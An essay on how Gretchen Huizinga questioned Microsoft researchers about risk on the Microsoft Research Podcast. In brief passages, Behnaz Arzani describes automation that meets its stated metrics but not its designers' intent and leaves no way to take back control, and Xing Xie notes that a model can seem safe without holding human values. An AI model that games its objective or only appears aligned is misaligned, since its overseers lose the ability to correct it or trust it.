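A sceptic could say that the host of a company podcast can never really press the company's researchers, and that a friendly question about sleepless nights only gives the appearance of doing so. Huizinga's interview with Ben Zorn, who worked on software reliability, gives this some support. In *How Programming Languages Quietly Run the World with Dr. Ben Zorn* (Microsoft Research, 2018), she supposed that Microsoft tests and verifies its software, and guessed that the makers of many other internet-connected devices do not.

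She then questioned him about those other devices. Zorn had mentioned a smart fork that counts how often its owner lifts it. "Who is the fork talking to?" she asked, and suggested that it might be giving away his password or revealing that he was out. She also asked whether a proposed quality label would cover security, and what would happen once the manufacturer stopped supporting the fork. Zorn passed on the FBI's advice to put such devices on a separate home network. "But who can do that?" Huizinga said. Zorn conceded that it was a concern.

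She asked good questions on behalf of ordinary users, and Microsoft could easily publish them because the fork was somebody else's. But she was just as insistent in the Czerwinski interview when she asked about Microsoft's own software, which suggests that she wasn't only tough on outsiders.

The best reply to the sceptic is that the podcast was meant to introduce the researchers, not to cross-examine them. For that purpose, she did more than she had to, especially when she asked Horvitz about the demon warning. The reply is a weaker defence of her stock question, "What keeps you up at night?", because the question lets guests choose their own risk, even one that has little to do with what they are building. A regular listener might think that Microsoft's researchers had faced hard questions about their work, although several of them had mostly chosen which risks to discuss.

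Huizinga asked her most direct question about Microsoft itself late in the run, in the interview with Amershi that Microsoft Research (2020) published on 5 February 2020. Amershi chaired a working group in Aether, Microsoft's company-wide effort on responsible AI. She had told Huizinga that she deliberately called harmful behaviour by AI a "failure" because developers gave lower priority to anything called an "issue". Huizinga brought up the excuses Buxton said he heard from developers, that they had no time or money and needed to ship. She then said Amershi's group was "a little bit putting the brakes on" and asked how much influence it had over the people releasing the technology.

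Amershi questioned the description. She said her group might need to slow some things down, but it was also developing methods that would let the company move quickly and carefully, so it was pressing the accelerator as well as the brakes. She did not say how much influence the group had. Huizinga then asked Amershi what kept her up at night.

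## The series she hosted from 2023 to 2025

When Huizinga returned in 2023, Microsoft Research was dividing the podcast into named series, each with its own format, rather than running a single weekly interview. Several people hosted the series. She worked on Collaborators, Abstracts and Ideas, and others ran the rest, such as What's Your Story, in which Johannes Gehrke talked with colleagues about their careers. Her title on the web pages for her episodes is still "Host of the Microsoft Research Podcast".

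| Series | Subject | First episode | Length | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | A joint project and the people behind it | 2023 | 42 to 55 minutes | How the project began, what could go wrong, what future the guests want |
| Abstracts | One new paper | 13 September 2023 | 8 to 19 minutes | Why it matters, earlier work, method, findings, who benefits, what remains unsolved |
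| Ideas | The beliefs behind a researcher's work | 11 April 2024 | 26 to 64 minutes | What started the guest's career, who influenced it, what could go wrong, the guest's most outrageous idea |

The lengths come from Microsoft Research's feed for April 2024 to May 2025 and include those of episodes with other hosts. The first Abstracts episode ran about 13 minutes.

Huizinga hosted all seven Abstracts episodes that Microsoft Research lists between 6 December 2023 and 16 April 2024. By that August she was sharing the series with Amber Tingle. Of the twelve episodes from 30 September 2024 to 22 May 2025, Tingle hosted five, Huizinga four and Bonnie Kruft one, and the host of the other two is unclear. Chris Stetkiewicz guest-hosted Ideas in February 2025, and a Collaborators episode on healthcare was released without Huizinga that May.

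In six transcripts from her three series, she asked some version of the risk question in all four long interviews and in neither of the two short ones.

### Software for managers

In *Collaborators*, Huizinga talked with Jina Suh and Shamsi Iqbal about software that would help managers use data when they make decisions about their staff. Suh is a researcher in the Human Understanding and Empathy group. Iqbal spent 13 years at Microsoft Research before moving to Viva Insights, a Microsoft product that gives companies data on how their people work. Suh said that leaders, from line managers to top executives, sometimes decide on a hunch or don't decide at all.

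Huizinga asked how the project came about, a question she calls "how I met your mother", and much of the interview was about working together. Iqbal admitted that as a researcher she had expected product teams to come to her if she had a compelling problem and a good solution, but she had since learned to start with what customers needed. She and Suh had already planned an internship project on conversations between managers and their staff when the technology industry went through "quite a tumultuous time" and Iqbal's organisation changed direction. Iqbal expected an argument when she told Suh they would have to start again, with senior leaders as the users, but Suh "didn't bat an eyelash".

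This was a useful account of how a company's priorities redirect its research. The change also made the software's potential consequences more serious, because it would now serve the people with the most power over the others in the data.

Huizinga told Iqbal, "I always ask what could possibly go wrong?" and added that some people hate the question. She then narrowed it by asking how to keep humans in the loop and avoid "outsourcing decision-making, writ large, to machines". Iqbal replied that data can show but not necessarily tell, so someone who knows the context has to explain why the numbers look as they do, although she allowed that AI might one day do this better. Suh had nearly the opposite concern, that leaders might not be motivated enough to engage with the data, and she wanted them to have a conversation with it. When Huizinga asked what that looked like, Suh said the most obvious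 example was a large language model that answers their questions.

The two guests had discussed leaders who rely on the software too much and leaders who ignore it, but had said nothing about the employees whose work produces the data. Suh brought them up herself a few minutes later, when Huizinga asked each guest what kind of workplace they hoped to create. Suh spoke of data "used for and against people at work" and said there was a lot of fear about surveillance. Huizinga responded with "Ooohh!" and "Yeah!" and then invited Iqbal to close the show. Iqbal said the ethical use of data was at the core of Microsoft's mission. She also hoped that better data would lead organisations to do things that were good for individuals too.

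Surveillance was the most serious risk anyone mentioned, and it came up in the last few minutes. Suh had already said that she and Iqbal had compared signals in Viva Insights data with workplace stress on a large scale. An employee would want to know what a manager can see and whether they can opt out. Huizinga had asked Czerwinski about privacy in 2018, so she may have run out of time. But her question about risk had pointed the guests towards machines replacing managers, and they answered accordingly.

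### Three guests on Ideas

In a 48-minute episode of *Ideas* in May 2024, Huizinga talked with Abigail Sellen, the director of Microsoft Research's lab in Cambridge, England, about how AI might affect the people who use it. Sellen trained as a psychologist. As a doctoral student in California, she encountered computers that engineers had designed for engineers, on which a short command could delete all of a user's files. Her supervisor, Don Norman, had the then-radical idea of designing computers for ordinary people.

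Some of the work at Sellen's lab supported an initiative called AI, Cognition, and the Economy, and Huizinga went through the name one word at a time. Sellen had the most to say about cognition. Many people work out what they think by writing, so they may not understand a subject as deeply if AI does the writing. They may also get worse at judging what the AI produces. Pilots train in simulators because they rely on autopilot so much that they forget key skills. Schools still teach arithmetic because people using calculators need to know whether an answer is roughly right, but nobody yet knows what the equivalent basics are for AI.

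Huizinga said she had been answering each of these questions in advance, "Yes. That's going to happen." She asked whether there was a plan if the research confirmed her answers. It was a good follow-up, because a promise of more research can easily end a discussion of risk. Sellen said her colleagues were also trying to design AI to help people think more deeply and creatively, and she didn't believe AI had to weaken the skills people want to keep.

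Most of the discussion of risk came before Huizinga's stock question. She said she asked all her guests "what could go wrong if you got everything right?", but then asked Sellen for some "more hopeful" futures. Sellen's examples included drug discovery, new materials to help with climate change, and personalised tutoring.

It was a pity, because this wording is better than "What keeps you up at night?" A guest cannot answer it by wishing for faster progress or more women in science, or by describing ordinary bugs, and has to discuss the harm a technology does when it works. Sellen's earlier worry about writing is an example, since people are more likely to stop writing for themselves if AI writes well.

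In answer to the series' question about outrageous ideas, Sellen said she had thought the dream of AI itself was outrageous. She had been a sceptic for many years and had not seen where deep learning was heading. This was a candid admission from the director of an AI research lab, and a reason to take her seriously when she said she could not predict whether the economy was headed for chaos.

A month before the Sellen episode, Huizinga talked with Rafah Hosn on *Ideas* about AI Frontiers, a group at Microsoft Research. Ece Kamar, who had told Huizinga in 2018 that general AI was very far off, led the group. Hosn's job was to help turn its research into something people could use. Huizinga said researchers were already "very thoughtful" about what could go wrong if they got everything right, and asked what concrete steps Hosn was taking.

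Hosn said her team consults colleagues responsible for privacy, law and responsible AI early on to avoid backtracking, then runs evaluations and checks everything again. "So by the time we're done, we know we're good, right," she said. She did not name a harm this process had caught or a project it had stopped, and Huizinga moved on to the topic of outrageous ideas.

Hosn had said earlier that researchers could no longer pilot something for three months and then spend a year making it into a product, because four other innovations would have topped it by the end of the pilot. Reviewers working to that schedule would have less time too. Her group also wanted to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for people) that keep learning as they work, so an agent could pass a review and then change. Huizinga had drawn out both facts but did not ask the obvious harder question of how Hosn's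 reviews dealt with them.

She did much better with Behnaz Arzani in June. Arzani works on the networks that connect Microsoft's datacentres. Software recalculates the best routes for traffic every five minutes, and has to do it again quickly if a link fails. According to the Microsoft Research transcript, Huizinga asked what could go wrong "if, in fact, you got everything right", and why Arzani no longer believed she could automate everything.

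Arzani first gave what she called the shallow answer, that she had watched too many films in which robots took over the world. She then described automation that does everything "perfectly by the objectives and metrics" its designers chose, but not what they actually want. She asked how they would take back control if they had automated everything and left themselves no way to intervene.

Huizinga asked whether a human would always have to be in the loop. Arzani said that people should at least keep a back door, a foolproof way to shut everything down. Huizinga then asked about corner cases, the unusual conditions in which a system fails, and Arzani said that finding all of them was essentially her current research.

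She later explained that, to save time, Microsoft's routing software sent small amounts of traffic by the shortest path and optimised only the rest. A colleague wanted to know how much worse this shortcut could be than the best possible solution. Arzani's team built MetaOpt, which searches for the inputs that make that gap largest, so that engineers can see the worst case before it affects customers.

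This safeguard helps, but it does not solve the problem Arzani began with. MetaOpt measures how far a shortcut falls short of a stated objective, so it cannot detect that the objective was the wrong one. The back door could also do a lot of harm if it shut off a network that many people depend on. Arzani had recalled that people called 911 when Facebook went down in 2014. Huizinga raised neither point, but she asked three connected questions about failure and got a specific danger, a proposed remedy and a line of research. That was more than either Sellen or Hosn gave her in reply to the stock question.

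### Ten minutes on AI and society

In Abstracts, Huizinga asked a fixed list of questions and had little time for anything else. The episodes had no teaser and included almost nothing about the guest's life. She asked for the background "in just a few sentences" and ended by asking about the outstanding challenges.

In May 2025, Huizinga spent just under 11 minutes on *Abstracts* discussing a white paper called *Societal AI* with Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia. Xie and his colleagues there had spent 30 months working with experts in psychology, sociology, law and philosophy. *Societal AI* is organised around ten research questions, some about how AI affects society and others about how social science could help make AI safer. In one project, the researchers used theories of human values from philosophy and the social sciences to develop a framework for comparing an AI model's values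 with people's. When Huizinga asked how hard that was, Xie said it wasn't easy, because social scientists and AI researchers speak different languages and work at very different speeds.

She never asked him what could go wrong. She came closest when she raised one of the paper's questions, about how to keep AI systems "safe, reliable, controllable" as they become more autonomous. She called it a big question for a lot of people, but then asked what framework he had used to study it, so he talked about methods. He said developers first have to embed human values in a model and then check that they have succeeded, because a model can seem safe and well behaved even if they haven't. His group was working on these checks with specialists in psychometrics, the science of psychological testing.

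Huizinga recalled discussing psychometrics with him in a December 2023 episode and said she would love to have "a bigger conversation" about it, then returned to the paper.

Xie's most striking claim was that AI is "becoming a social actor" and no longer just a technical tool. Huizinga said "Mmm" and he carried on. He also said the paper highlighted emerging risks that needed timely attention, but he did not name them and she did not ask. The outstanding challenges he named at the end were about research: how to build a field across disciplines, reconcile their different timelines and train people who can work in both.

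The short format only partly explains this. Huizinga's next two Abstracts episodes ran for about 17 and 14 minutes, so there was time for one more question. A listener would have had to read the white paper to learn what worried Xie about AI and society.

### Her last episode and the hosts in 2026

The latest episode that names Huizinga as host is a 14-minute episode of *Abstracts*, published on 22 May 2025. She and Lu discussed AI models that biologists use to analyse individual cells. Developers train these models on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, and claim that the models learn general facts about biology.

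Most earlier tests first gave the models extra training for a specific task. Alex Lu pointed out that this training can hide whether a model had already learned any biology, and that it is impossible when a scientist is looking for a kind of cell nobody has identified. He and his colleagues therefore tested two popular models without extra training, checking whether similar cells ended up close together in the models' internal representations. Both models did substantially worse than older and simpler methods.

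Huizinga did not ask what could go wrong in this interview, but she hardly needed to, since the paper was about something that had already gone wrong. She drew out the consequence that scientists were adopting tools that might not be reliable. So an Abstracts interview could be quite critical of AI when the paper was.

She signed off with "See you next time on Abstracts!", so the episode does not sound like a farewell. Microsoft Research released 17 more items in the feed by 20 April 2026, including trailers and introductions, and none of the descriptions mentions her. Most of those from the summer of 2025 belonged to either a series on medicine hosted by Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, or one on AI testing hosted by Kathleen Sullivan. The Ideas series continued without her, and her first two guests from 2017 each led an episode, Eric Horvitz on biosecurity in October 2025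 and Jaime Teevan on the future of work in April 2026.

After that, Microsoft Research published nothing on the podcast until 6 October 2026, when it released an interview with the researcher Jennifer Neville. The episode's description does not name the interviewer, so there is a small chance that it was Huizinga.

Microsoft Research listed four current hosts in November 2026. Doug Burger, who leads Microsoft Research, hosts The Shape of Things to Come, a series about AI. Weishung Liu interviews researchers about their careers. Anson Ho and Sowbhagya Suresh have each presented an edition of Research Focus, a round-up of the company's latest research.
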